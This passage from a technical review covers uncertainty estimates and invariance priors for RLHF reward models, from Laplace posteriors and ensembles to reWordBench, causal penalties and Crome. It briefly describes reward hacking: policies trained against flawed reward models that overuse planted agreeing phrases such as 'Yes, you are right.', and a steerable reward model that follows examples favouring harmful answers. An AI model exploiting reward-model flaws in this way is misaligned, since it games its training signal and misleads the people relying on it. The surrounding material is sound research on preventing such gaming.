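Xiao and Yu trained four simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d, with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The robots received only a total score at the end of each run. Over five training runs per task, Xiao and Yu's method learned faster and reached higher scores than methods that used the total alone, spread it evenly over the steps, or estimated each step's contribution from random subsets of steps. The largest improvement was on HalfCheetah, whose rewards vary smoothly.

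The squared-exponential kernel was the best of three on every robot except Walker2d, where it was the worst. Xiao and Yu suggest that Walker2d's rewards may change abruptly. The best initial lengthscale also varied, from 10 on HalfCheetah to an intermediate value on Walker2d. Xiao and Yu chose these four tasks because not all the standard ones suit a model of correlated steps, and they describe two more recent methods but did not compare theirs with them. The results support using the kernel on suitable tasks but not by default. The robots trained only on the network's predictions, so the Gaussian process shaped the learning but did not provide error bars. The scores came from a simulator instead of people.

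### Raw inputs and learned features

Critics object that a kernel on raw inputs carries little information in high dimensions. If two inputs have $d$ independent coordinates, each with variance 1, their squared distance is about $2d$. With a lengthscale of 1, a typical pair has a correlation of 0.14 in two dimensions but 0.00005 in ten, where almost nothing learned about one input applies to another. A longer lengthscale does not solve the problem, because the kernel then treats all inputs as about equally similar. In 1,000 dimensions, a lengthscale of about 32 gives a typical pair a correlation of 0.37, but about 95% of pairs fall between 0.34 and 0.40.

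Bıyık and colleagues accept much of this. Their method assumes a small number of features, and they say it is unrealistic to expect good results when the input is a complete trajectory.

Defenders reply that the kernel can act on learned features. A pretrained network turns each answer into a vector, and the modeller applies the kernel to these vectors, perhaps after reducing their dimension. Distance then reflects what the network has learned about language, and real answers may occupy a much smaller region than the one spanned by the independent coordinates in the calculation above. A linear final layer with a Gaussian prior on its weights is already a Gaussian process of this kind, and a squared-exponential kernel would allow the reward to be a nonlinear function of the features. The computation is also manageable, as Benavoli and Azzimonti use a variational approximation to apply one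 of their preference models to a large film-recommendation dataset.

This is a good reply to the argument about dimensions, but the prior is then only as good as the features. Neither the robot studies nor Xiao and Yu's experiments tested it on text. Bıyık and colleagues want to learn the features and the reward together, but 15 answers are far too few to learn a representation of language, so the features would have to come from other data.

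Active questioning could even hide a bad representation. Suppose the network places the two sentences about pills and alcohol only 0.1 lengthscales apart. The question that would expose the mistake has an expected information gain of about 0.005 bits, so the algorithm is very unlikely to ask it.

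## The case for keeping the prior on network weights

A kernel over text must specify which answers should get similar rewards, and nobody knows how to write a good one by hand. Pretraining offers a way around this, because a judgement that depends on an answer's words in a complicated way may depend on a language model's features in a simple way. The two sentences about pills and alcohol differ by a single word, but different text usually follows them, so training a network to predict text should lead it to represent them differently. On this view, the network already contains most of the useful prior knowledge, and the engineer needs only a simple prior over how to combine its features.

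*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence for this. It fitted rewards that were linear in the frozen features of language models, using pairs of more and less toxic answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model instead of a 1-billion-parameter one, the linear reward's accuracy on pairs rose from 75.2% to 77.3%. Its F1 score for spotting single toxic answers, which penalises both misses and false alarms, rose from 0.75 to 0.85. For helpfulness, accuracy rose only from 72.5% to 72.9%. For both toxicity and helpfulness, the judgements came from another model instead of people.

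### The kernel inside a linear head

Let $z(x)$ be the learned features of answer $x$, and let the reward be $r(x) = \theta^\top z(x)$. The usual prior, $\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \lambda^{-1} I)$, is isotropic, meaning it has the same variance in every direction. Because the reward is linear in $\theta$, this prior makes $r$ a Gaussian process whose kernel is the scaled inner product of the features, $z(x)^\top z(x') / \lambda$.

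An engineer who prefers the prior on network weights to a Gaussian process is still using a Gaussian process, but with a kernel determined by pretraining. Much of the dispute is about whether the engineer should specify the kernel instead.

The weight-space form also suits large datasets because the size of its matrix depends on the number of features, not the number of comparisons.

### The Laplace approximation step by step

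The engineer first trains the reward model with ordinary weight decay. This finds the most probable weights $\theta^*$ under an isotropic Gaussian prior, as *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) notes.

The next step measures how sharply the fit worsens around $\theta^*$. For a linear head with the Bradley–Terry model, the curvature matrix is

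$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the observed choice. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is at most 0.25 and shrinks towards zero as $p_i$ approaches 0 or 1, so a comparison adds little information when the model's prediction is nearly certain.

The approximate posterior is $\mathcal{N}(\theta^*, H^{-1})$. For two new answers with feature difference $d$, the predicted difference in reward is $\theta^{*\top} d$ and its variance is $d^\top H^{-1} d$.

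The earlier confusion between helpfulness and length shows why this variance is useful. Suppose each answer has two features, helpful and long, each 0 or 1, and $\lambda = 1$. A judge sees 100 pairs in which one answer is both helpful and long and the other is neither, and picks the first answer 73 times. The most probable weights are 0.49 for each feature. For another pair of the same kind, the predicted difference is 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.22. For a short helpful answer against a long unhelpful one, the predicted difference is 0 with a standard deviation of 1.41, the same as under the prior. The posterior is correctly uncertain about this second pair, because the data cannot distinguish a preference for helpfulness from a preference for length.

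### Last layers and adapters

The Laplace approximation uses a curvature matrix with a row and a column for every weight. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, trained about 6 million weights of a small reward model, for which the full matrix would have about 36 trillion entries. They therefore applied the approximation only to the last layer, where roughly 512 weights give a matrix of about 262,000 entries.

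A last-layer posterior treats the features as known. If the network gives two answers identical features, then $d = 0$, and the posterior assigns probability 1 to their rewards being equal. This is a serious defect if one answer contains the word "never" and the features don't capture it.

*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) gives a partial defence. It compares the Gaussian process kernels implied by a last-layer approximation and by one that covers the whole network. For randomly initialised networks, it finds no regime in which restricting the approximation to the last layer worsens the fit. The paper suggests that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, not from the features themselves. But the theoretical result is about random networks, so it doesn't guarantee that a pretrained network has separated any particular pair of sentences.

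Adapters are a compromise. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin ones, which are the only weights that training changes. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and rank 16, that means about 66,000 trainable weights instead of 4.2 million. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) sets out the Laplace version, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2024:

1. Fine-tune the adapters as usual.
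2. Place an isotropic Gaussian prior on their weights and estimate the curvature, storing each layer's part as a product of two small matrices.
3. Replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights, so that a Gaussian over weights becomes a Gaussian over outputs.
4. Sample outputs and average the resulting predictions.

The features in this linear model are the output's gradients with respect to the adapter weights. The kernel is therefore the inner product of two answers' gradients divided by $\lambda$, which is a neural tangent kernel restricted to the adapters. Two answers with the same final features can still have different gradients, so this version can capture uncertainty that a last-layer posterior cannot. The posterior is centred on the weights from ordinary fine-tuning, so the added prior affects the error bars but not the predicted rewards.

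Simplifying the covariance can make predictions less accurate and less well calibrated. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in an earlier comparison, sampling with the full covariance gave the most accurate and best-calibrated predictions. *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025) used only the diagonal for a small head on a LoRA-tuned question-answering model. When the model could decline to answer questions it had low confidence on, the Laplace version was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary one.

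Even people sympathetic to these methods still complain about how much computation they require. In *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) call the Laplace posterior over reward-model weights theoretically grounded, but note that the most principled Bayesian methods are often too computationally demanding for widespread real-time use.

### How an ensemble represents uncertainty

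An ensemble replaces the formula for a posterior with several trained models. Each member scores the answer. The mean of the scores is the predicted reward, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. To save computation, the members usually share a pretrained network and have separate heads or adapters.

Whether disagreement between ensemble members reveals missing data depends on why the members differ. In the helpfulness example, suppose each member is a linear head whose starting weights come from the prior. The comparisons push both weights by the same amount, so training without weight decay never changes the difference between them. That difference determines how each head ranks helpful short answers against unhelpful long ones, so the heads keep their random initial disagreement about these pairs, which correctly indicates that the data doesn't cover them. Ordinary weight decay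 would remove this disagreement by making all the heads converge on the same weights, even though the data still wouldn't cover these pairs.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, avoids this by penalising each head's distance from its own starting weights instead of from zero. It also penalises the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, so the harmless additive constant does not inflate the standard deviation.

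The table gives the standard deviation of the reward difference in the example under several methods. The ensemble figures assume many linear heads, training run to completion, and penalties as strong as the prior.

| Method | Helpful and long vs neither | Helpful and short vs unhelpful and long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laplace, full covariance | 0.22 | 1.41 |
| Laplace, diagonal only | 0.31 | 0.31 |
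| Ensemble with ordinary weight decay | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble tied to its starting weights | 0.03 | 1.41 |
| The same, with resampled comparisons for each head | 0.22 | 1.41 |

The diagonal version misses the problem because it ignores that the data constrain the sum of the two weights but not their difference. The ensemble tied to its starting weights detects the problem but is overconfident about familiar pairs, because all its heads were trained on the same 100 choices. Training each head on a random resample of the comparisons fixes this. An ensemble can therefore come close to the Bayesian answer, but it can also fail completely if it is built carelessly.

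### RewardUQ's comparison of methods

The ETH researchers tested four designs: 20 small network heads on frozen features, 8 LoRA adapters, a linear head with a Laplace posterior, and dropout. The dropout method computes an implicit reward from a fine-tuned model's answer probabilities, then randomly switches off features 20 times and measures how much the reward changes. The researchers trained on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons.

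They gave each answer an interval of $r \pm \beta u$, where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty, and called a prediction confident when the two answers' intervals did not overlap. Their score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. If $A$ is accuracy, $C$ the share of all comparisons that are confident and correct, and $W$ the share that are confident and wrong, the score is

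$$\frac{C}{A + 0.2\,(1 - A)} - \frac{W}{(1 - A) + 0.2\,A}$$

A model with 80% accuracy, $C = 0.40$ and $W = 0.04$ scores $0.48 - 0.11 = 0.37$.

The Laplace head scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small heads after training on the smallest dataset, UltraFeedback. The starting network mattered more than the choice of method. Some runs began with general Qwen 3 models, and others with Skywork versions of the same models, already trained further on about 26 million preference pairs. The Skywork versions were consistently more accurate and made more confident correct predictions. The two methods that relied on frozen features gained the most from starting with Skywork. With general Qwen 3 models, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which change the network itself.

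This supports the central claim of the weight-space case, because good features improved the reward model more than the choice of uncertainty method did. But the best features were learned from 26 million other comparisons, so the "prior" in those runs was largely a previous reward model, including any mistakes it had learned.

The calibration results are encouraging. For the general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, predicted preference probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 10 percentage points on average under every method. But the ensemble of small heads was much less reliable with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The score also improved less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

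The test penalises some useful models because it computes each answer's interval separately. Uncertainty about something both answers share, such as the prompt, widens both intervals even though it cancels in the comparison. The researchers also used $\beta = 2$ for the ensembles and dropout but 0.5 for the Laplace head, and they simplified the Laplace head's curvature matrix by dropping the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$. In the helpfulness example, dropping these factors would cut the standard deviation for familiar pairs from 0.22 to 0.10.

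### Choosing comparisons with a Laplace posterior

Cercola and colleagues used their last-layer posterior to decide which answers a judge should compare. Their method samples a reward function from the posterior and takes the candidate answer with the highest reward under that function. It then picks a second answer, either a strong one or the one whose chance of winning is most uncertain. A setting $\alpha$ mixes these two rules, with 0 using only uncertainty and 1 using only strength.

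The experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and a separate reward model in place of human judges. After 1,400 comparisons, the Bayesian versions averaged between 57.7% and 59.7% accuracy over three runs, while a baseline that chose pairs at random averaged 56.1%. After 3,500 comparisons, a single run of each gave between 58.7% and 63.5%, compared with 54.9% for the baseline.

These gains are promising but noisy. The baseline did worse with more data, and each test used at most 1,000 comparisons. The best result in the longer test came from $\alpha = 1$, a setting that never selects a rival for its uncertainty. Some of the benefit may therefore come from showing the judge strong answers.

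Cercola and colleagues also compared their method with a Gaussian process on the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimisation problem with a narrow curved valley. In two dimensions, their method's final error was 44% lower. In ten, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while their method completed all 4,000. They present this as evidence that Gaussian processes scale poorly, but the implementation is a more likely cause. The 650 comparisons involve at most 1,300 points. A kernel matrix of that size takes about 14 megabytes, and the machine had 13 gigabytes of memory. A Gaussian process's running time does grow cubically, but this one failed long before that growth would have made it impossible to run.

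### A prior on the preference probability

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes an in-context reward model that reads several example comparisons in its prompt and then judges a new pair. Its prior is what the network learned during training about how one comparison affects the prediction for another, which the kernel determines in a Gaussian process. The network's weights stay fixed when the examples change.

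For each answer, the model outputs a utility $u$ and a confidence score $s$. The outputs for the two answers define a Beta distribution over the probability that the judge prefers the first. Its mean is the Bradley–Terry probability $\sigma(u_1 - u_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the confidence scores control how narrow it is. Training rewards the model for predicting the observed choice and penalises the Beta distribution for its KL divergence from a uniform prior. With $N$ examples in the prompt, the penalty has weight $\lambda / N$.

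Hong and colleagues prove that, for each training comparison taken separately, the best mean is

$$\mu^* = \frac{1 + N/\lambda}{2 + N/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the ideal confidence for a comparison is 92% after one example and 98.8% after eight, whereas the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would keep pushing the probability towards 100%. A weakness is that this ideal depends on the number of examples and not on whether they agree. In practice, one network has to fit many comparisons at once, so conflicting data can still lower its confidence.

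Accuracy on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. A conventional Bradley–Terry model scored 70.2% without any examples, so the main advantage of using examples is that users can change the standard of judgement without retraining. They can change it in any direction, and when the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers, the model followed them with up to 89% accuracy.

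The prior clearly improved calibration. In one test, Hong and colleagues reversed a fraction of the examples and checked whether the model reversed the same fraction of its judgements. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.25 without the penalty and 0.10 with it. They also trained a small language model on mathematics using the scores as rewards. It reached 53.8% on a standard test, compared with 51.4% when trained with a conventional reward model and 50.4% when rewarded by checking the answers directly. These results favour large networks, but the better calibration came from a prior on outputs, which weakens the case for keeping the prior on the weights.

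### Auditing a trained model's reward

The Alignment Auditor applies the linear head to inverse reinforcement learning. Bou and colleagues paired answers to the same prompts from language models before and after training to reduce toxicity, then inferred a reward under which the later model's answers scored higher. A toxicity classifier had supplied the true reward, so they could compare the inferred reward with it.

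Bou and colleagues fitted the posterior in five rounds, each using the previous posterior as its prior, and tracked the logarithm of the covariance matrix's determinant, which falls as the posterior narrows. It was −196 after a single-round fit and −897 after five rounds, while accuracy on pairs was 76.0% and 75.2% respectively. They take the lower log-determinant as a dramatic reduction in ambiguity. However, exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the same data arrive together or in five batches, so a narrower result has to come from additional data or from the approximation.

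The approximation is a particular concern because it treats the weights as independent. In the helpfulness example, it gives the same figures as the diagonal row of the table, with a standard deviation of 0.31 when the true value is 1.41. Such a narrow posterior can hide the ambiguity an auditor is looking for.

Other results are stronger. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested whether the reward's variance could identify the affected answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the variance scored between 0.86 and 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the mean reward and 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity classifier. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and an answer's distance from the training data. This high correlation is less surprising given that, in a linear model with standardised features, the variance is a weighted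 squared distance from the average answer.

### What an isotropic prior assumes

Critics object that an isotropic prior on weights does not represent anyone's beliefs. Bou and colleagues describe theirs as an initial belief that "no feature is more important than any other", but few people have views about individual features of a neural network. The prior also depends on the arbitrary units of the features. Doubling one feature's scale quadruples its contribution to the prior variance of the reward.

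Defenders reply that the weights have no meaning on their own, and that only the function they produce matters. Under the prior, answers with similar features probably have similar rewards. Many people would accept this assumption for features from a good language model.

The reply is sound, but it requires the engineer to examine the prior over functions. Suppose each answer has 2,048 standardised features and each weight has a seemingly harmless prior variance of 1. The difference in reward between two typical answers then has a standard deviation of about 64. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies that a judge would pick the better answer more than 95% of the time in about 96% of random pairs. Nobody believes that human judges are so decisive. Reducing the variance of each weight to 1/4,096 lowers the standard deviation to 1, but the engineer can only find that number by thinking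 about rewards instead of weights. *RewardUQ* chose $\lambda$ by testing several values on held-out comparisons, which is a reasonable substitute when the held-out answers resemble those the model will later score.

Tuning $\lambda$ changes the size of the rewards but not which features can affect them. A language model's features also encode an answer's length, tone and formatting, because these help to predict text, and an isotropic prior treats these features the same as those that encode meaning. Bou and colleagues suggest priors that learn which features matter, as well as deep kernels, which would apply a more flexible kernel to learned features. Both suggestions move towards a function-space prior.

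## The case for building invariance into the reward

A modeller who knows that rewording an answer should not change its reward can build this invariance into the reward model instead of inferring it from comparisons. Each comparison then provides more information, because a judgement about one answer applies to every rewording of it.

"Invariance" has two meanings here. Input invariance, described so far, is a property of a single reward function. Policy invariance is a relation between reward functions that assign different rewards but make the same behaviour best. Recent work on chatbots mostly concerns input invariance, while policy invariance matters mainly for learning from demonstrations.

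### Averaging over equivalent inputs

Suppose some set of transformations should leave the reward unchanged. Combining or reversing them should leave it unchanged too, and all the resulting transformations form a group $G$. van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood*, review a simple way to build an invariant function, which is to take an ordinary function $g$ and add up its values over all the transformed versions of an input. Dividing by the number of transformations turns the sum into an average:

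$$f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{t \in G} g(t(x))$$

If $g$ has a Gaussian process prior with kernel $k$, then $f$ is also a Gaussian process, and its kernel averages over both inputs:

$$k_G(x, x') = \frac{1}{|G|^2} \sum_{t \in G} \sum_{t' \in G} k(t(x), t'(x'))$$

For example, if flipping the sign of $x$ should not matter, then $k_G(-1, 1) = k_G(1, 1)$, so observing a noise-free reward of 1 at $x = 1$ also fixes the reward at $x = -1$ to 1. With an ordinary squared-exponential kernel of variance 1 and lengthscale 1, the prediction at $x = -1$ would be 0.14, with a variance of 0.98.

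*Convolutional Gaussian Processes* (2017) cites a theorem that functions drawn from the prior are invariant to a transformation only if the kernel stays the same when the transformation is applied to just one of its two inputs. Many papers use a weaker condition, in which the same transformation is applied to both inputs, as *Triply-Scalable Equivariant Gaussian Process Modeling* (2026) points out. The squared-exponential kernel meets the weaker condition for sign flips, since $k(-x, -x') = k(x, x')$, but functions drawn from it are not symmetric.

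Averaging can make the prior variance uneven across inputs. In the sign-flip example, the variance is 1 at $x = 0$ but falls towards 0.5 far from zero, where $g(x)$ and $g(-x)$ are nearly independent and partly cancel out. *Symmetry-Aware Bayesian Optimization via Max Kernels* (2025) describes an alternative that compares two inputs using their closest transformed versions. For sign flips, this means replacing $x$ with $|x|$, which keeps the variance at 1 everywhere. The paper proves that the method gives a valid Gaussian process if there is a map that sends each set of equivalent inputs to one representative and preserves these smallest distances. For paraphrases, such a map would have to give every meaning its own standard wording.

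### Constraints, soft priors and extra data

Exact invariance is often too strong. van der Wilk and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where ignoring rotation helps a model recognise a tilted 2 but prevents it from telling a 6 from a 9. Exact invariance to paraphrase has a similar problem, because a long chain of rewordings that each barely change the meaning can end in a different meaning.

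They therefore focus on a softer property that they call insensitivity. It requires that a random transformation of the input, $x_a$, rarely changes the function by much:

$$P\left(\left[f(x) - f(x_a)\right]^2 > L\right) < \epsilon$$

A modeller can make the reward approximately invariant by averaging $g$ over a chosen distribution of transformed inputs instead of the whole group. With $f(x) = \tfrac{3}{4}g(x) + \tfrac{1}{4}g(-x)$ and the same squared-exponential kernel, the rewards at 1 and −1 have a prior correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.14 under the ordinary kernel and 1 under exact invariance. A reward observed at one point is then informative about the other but does not determine it.

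Data augmentation leaves the prior unchanged and adds transformed copies of the training examples with the same labels. This can work as well as an invariant prior for fitting a function. *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-Dimensional Kernel Methods* (2021) notes that using an invariant kernel is equivalent to using an ordinary dot-product kernel and adding every transformed copy of every training input. But nobody can list every paraphrase of an answer, so augmentation for text covers only a sample of them.

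Augmentation can also make the error bars too narrow, because the copies are not real observations. Suppose an answer's reward has a prior variance of 1 and a judge scores the answer once, with noise variance 1. The posterior variance is 0.5. If an engineer adds nine paraphrases with the same score and the model treats all ten scores as independent measurements of the same reward, the variance falls to 0.09. An invariant prior would leave the variance at 0.5.

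### How rewording affects real reward models

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leading reward models are already invariant to harmless changes. It applied 28 transformations to comparisons from RewardBench, usually changing both answers in the same way so that the better one stayed better. Some changes followed fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitated everyday noise, with typos, paraphrases and repeated translation into Spanish and back. The rest targeted particular subjects, for example by renaming the variables in a program.

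All ten reward models tested lost accuracy, in some cases falling below chance. One test used a quirk of RewardBench's mathematics problems, in which the correct answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one always followed a heading. Swapping these formats reduced a model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. The models' ranking also changed, with the most accurate of the seven that output a score losing first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

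Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model $r$ on answers $y$ with human scores $s$, adding a penalty for scoring an answer differently from its paraphrase $\tilde{y}$:

$$\left(r(x, y) - s\right)^2 + \alpha\left(r(x, y) - r(x, \tilde{y})\right)^2$$

This penalty acts as a soft prior. With the paper's setting of $\alpha = 10$, it corresponds to assuming that the difference between the original's reward and the paraphrase's has a standard deviation about 0.32 times that of the noise in the scores. The paper compares the penalty with data augmentation, which gives the paraphrase the original's score. The table shows accuracy before and after the transformations.

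| Category | Standard training | Augmentation | Paraphrase penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty beat augmentation on the transformed comparisons in every category. The most encouraging result is that it also helped with transformations absent from training. But the headline claim that the penalty roughly halved the loss of accuracy on Chat Hard overstates the improvement. The loss fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original comparisons. Accuracy on the transformed comparisons rose by 3.6 points on Chat Hard and fell by 2.2 on Safety. Wu and colleagues reply that overfitting to the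 benchmark may have inflated the original scores.

They also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers or to choose answers for further training. Answers obtained with the penalised model won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with the standard one. The judge was Llama-3-70B, which had also written the training paraphrases, so human judges would provide a useful check.

### Counterfactual invariance

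A language model can write a paraphrase easily, but it is much harder to produce the answer that someone would have written if they had kept it to half the length. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define invariance for such cases. Let $Z$ be the factor that should not matter, such as length, and let $X(z)$ be the text that would have existed if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

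$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Nobody observes both versions of the text, so this condition cannot be checked directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive patterns that an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. Its predictions must be independent of $Z$, either overall or among examples with the same label, depending on how the data arose. Training can then penalise departures from the appropriate pattern.

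The choice between the two patterns matters. Suppose 80% of the long answers in a dataset are correct but only 40% of the short ones are, because of how the data was selected. A reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones ignores length, but it averages 0.8 for long answers and 0.4 for short ones. A penalty that demands overall independence would penalize this difference and push the model to discard information about correctness. A penalty applied separately to correct and wrong answers would not, because the reward is the same at every length within each group.

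An unchanged distribution of rewards does not guarantee invariance. If lengthening the answers raised half of the rewards from 0 to 1 and lowered the other half from 1 to 0, every reward would change but the distribution would stay the same.

Invariance is useful because it carries over to new data. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the causal structure, the invariant predictor with the lowest training error is also the best invariant predictor on data where only the spurious association has changed. This guarantee does not cover predictors that rely on length.

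### A causal penalty on rewards

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied this idea to reward models. They sort answers into bins by the irrelevant factor, such as length, and add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{m, m'} \mathrm{MMD}\left(P_m, P_{m'}\right)$$

Here $P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. The unconditional version applies the penalty to all answers together, while the conditional version applies it separately to chosen and rejected answers.

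In one experiment, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer in 80% of comparisons and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained a Llama-3 8B model against each reward and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and the conditional one to 19.8%. However, the user's suggested answer was correct in every prompt, so the test does not show whether the model would agree with a false claim.

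Another experiment used reviews in which every positive example mentioned one concept, such as acting. On Yelp reviews, both penalties reduced the bias and raised accuracy. On IMDB film reviews, the conditional penalty removed the most bias but greatly reduced accuracy. The figures in the table are averages over three concepts, and a bias of zero is ideal.

| Reward model | Size of bias | Accuracy without the concept | Accuracy with the concept |
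| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 18.2 | 74.4% | 73.9% |
| Unconditional penalty | 11.7 | 87.9% | 88.0% |
| Conditional penalty | 6.2 | 60.6% | 57.6% |

If the classes were balanced, guessing between positive and negative would be right about half the time, so the conditional version had lost most of the information it needed to tell them apart. A reward that gives every answer the same score is perfectly invariant, so a measure of bias means little without a measure of accuracy.

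Wang and colleagues also tested length and discrimination. Both versions had better win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. On a set of questions that vary the age, race and gender of the person described, the average discrimination score fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one.

### Causal rubrics and tied pairs

The causal penalty requires someone to name the irrelevant factor in advance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, which instead starts from the qualities that should matter. For each question, a language model lists these qualities, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

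To teach invariance, Crome takes two answers and pairs them with an unrelated question. Neither answer is now relevant, so whatever differences remain should earn nothing, and the pair gets a tie label. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two rewards and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the loss for a tied pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal. It rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1 and to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

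Srivastava and colleagues also tried labelling paraphrases as ties, but they warn that a rewrite meant to change only the style can change the content too. Pairing the original answers with a different question avoids this risk, but a tie is not always the right label. If one answer insults the user, most people would prefer the other even when both are off topic.

For Gemma-2-9B with the Bradley–Terry model, average accuracy on RewardBench was 79.1% with ordinary training, 83.5% with an earlier augmentation method called RRM, and 85.5% with Crome. Most of Crome's gain over RRM came from Safety, where accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.1%. Accuracy on Chat Hard fell from 69.2% to 65.8%. For a different design that compares two answers directly, the average rose from 82.5% with RRM to 87.8% with Crome.

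The Crome paper rebuilt reWordBench from its description because the benchmark was not yet public. In the direct-comparison design, Crome did better than RRM on 21 of 23 transformations. Its accuracy still dropped considerably from the original benchmark to the transformed one, by 19.8% compared with 21.5% for RRM. Crome's advantage on the transformed inputs therefore comes mostly from its higher accuracy overall.

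An ablation gives better evidence that the tied pairs themselves help. Every version that included some kind of tied pair outperformed a version trained only on the improved and worsened answers.

### Separating the representation

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid naming either the relevant or the irrelevant qualities. Their reward model, CausalRM, splits a language model's features into a causal part and a non-causal part, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. A second predictor predicts people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training changes the features to make those predictions fail. A reconstruction term ensures that the two parts together retain the original information, and another term limits how much information the causal part can hold.

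CausalRM averaged 85.6% accuracy on new kinds of mathematics problems, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model, and 62.3% on new kinds of dialogue, compared with 59.7%. Yang and colleagues repeated the planted-phrase test with "Sure, here is the response:", adding it to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. On test data from the same source, the standard model lost 11.4 points of accuracy and CausalRM lost 1.7. CausalRM's average reward also hardly varied with the length of a mathematical solution.

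The training objective does not fully explain these results. The planted phrase predicts which answer people chose, so the second predictor could use it, and training tends to remove it from the non-causal part. The preference loss tends to put it in the causal part. Only the causal part's limited capacity counteracts this, and a short, highly predictive phrase uses little of that capacity. CausalRM may be more robust in practice, but labelling one part "causal" does not ensure that it contains only causal features.

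### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Policy invariance has an exact theory. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding a certain kind of term to a reward never changes which behaviour is best. If $R_0$ is the original reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\phi$ is any function of the state, the new reward is

$$R(s, a, s') = R_0(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

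This is called potential-based shaping. The added terms cancel along any path, except for one that depends on the starting state and one that depends on the final state. For example, suppose a robot moves from A to B to C and earns 10 for reaching C, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Its discounted total is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If $\phi$ is 5 at B and 0 elsewhere, the two steps earn 4.5 and 5 instead of 0 and 10, but the total is still $4.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 9$. The harmless constant that can differ between prompts in a text reward model is a simple case of this, with the prompt as the starting state.

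A standard kernel over reward functions ignores these equivalences. *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced BO-IRL, which takes them into account. The reward has a few parameters $\theta$, and a Gaussian process models how badly each setting of $\theta$ explains the demonstrations, whereas GPIRL puts the Gaussian process on the reward itself. Evaluating a setting requires planning, which is slow, so BO-IRL uses Bayesian optimisation to choose which setting to try next.

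The kernel compares reward functions by how they score particular paths. For an expert's path $\tau$, BO-IRL draws a set $F$ of random paths with the same starting point and length, and computes

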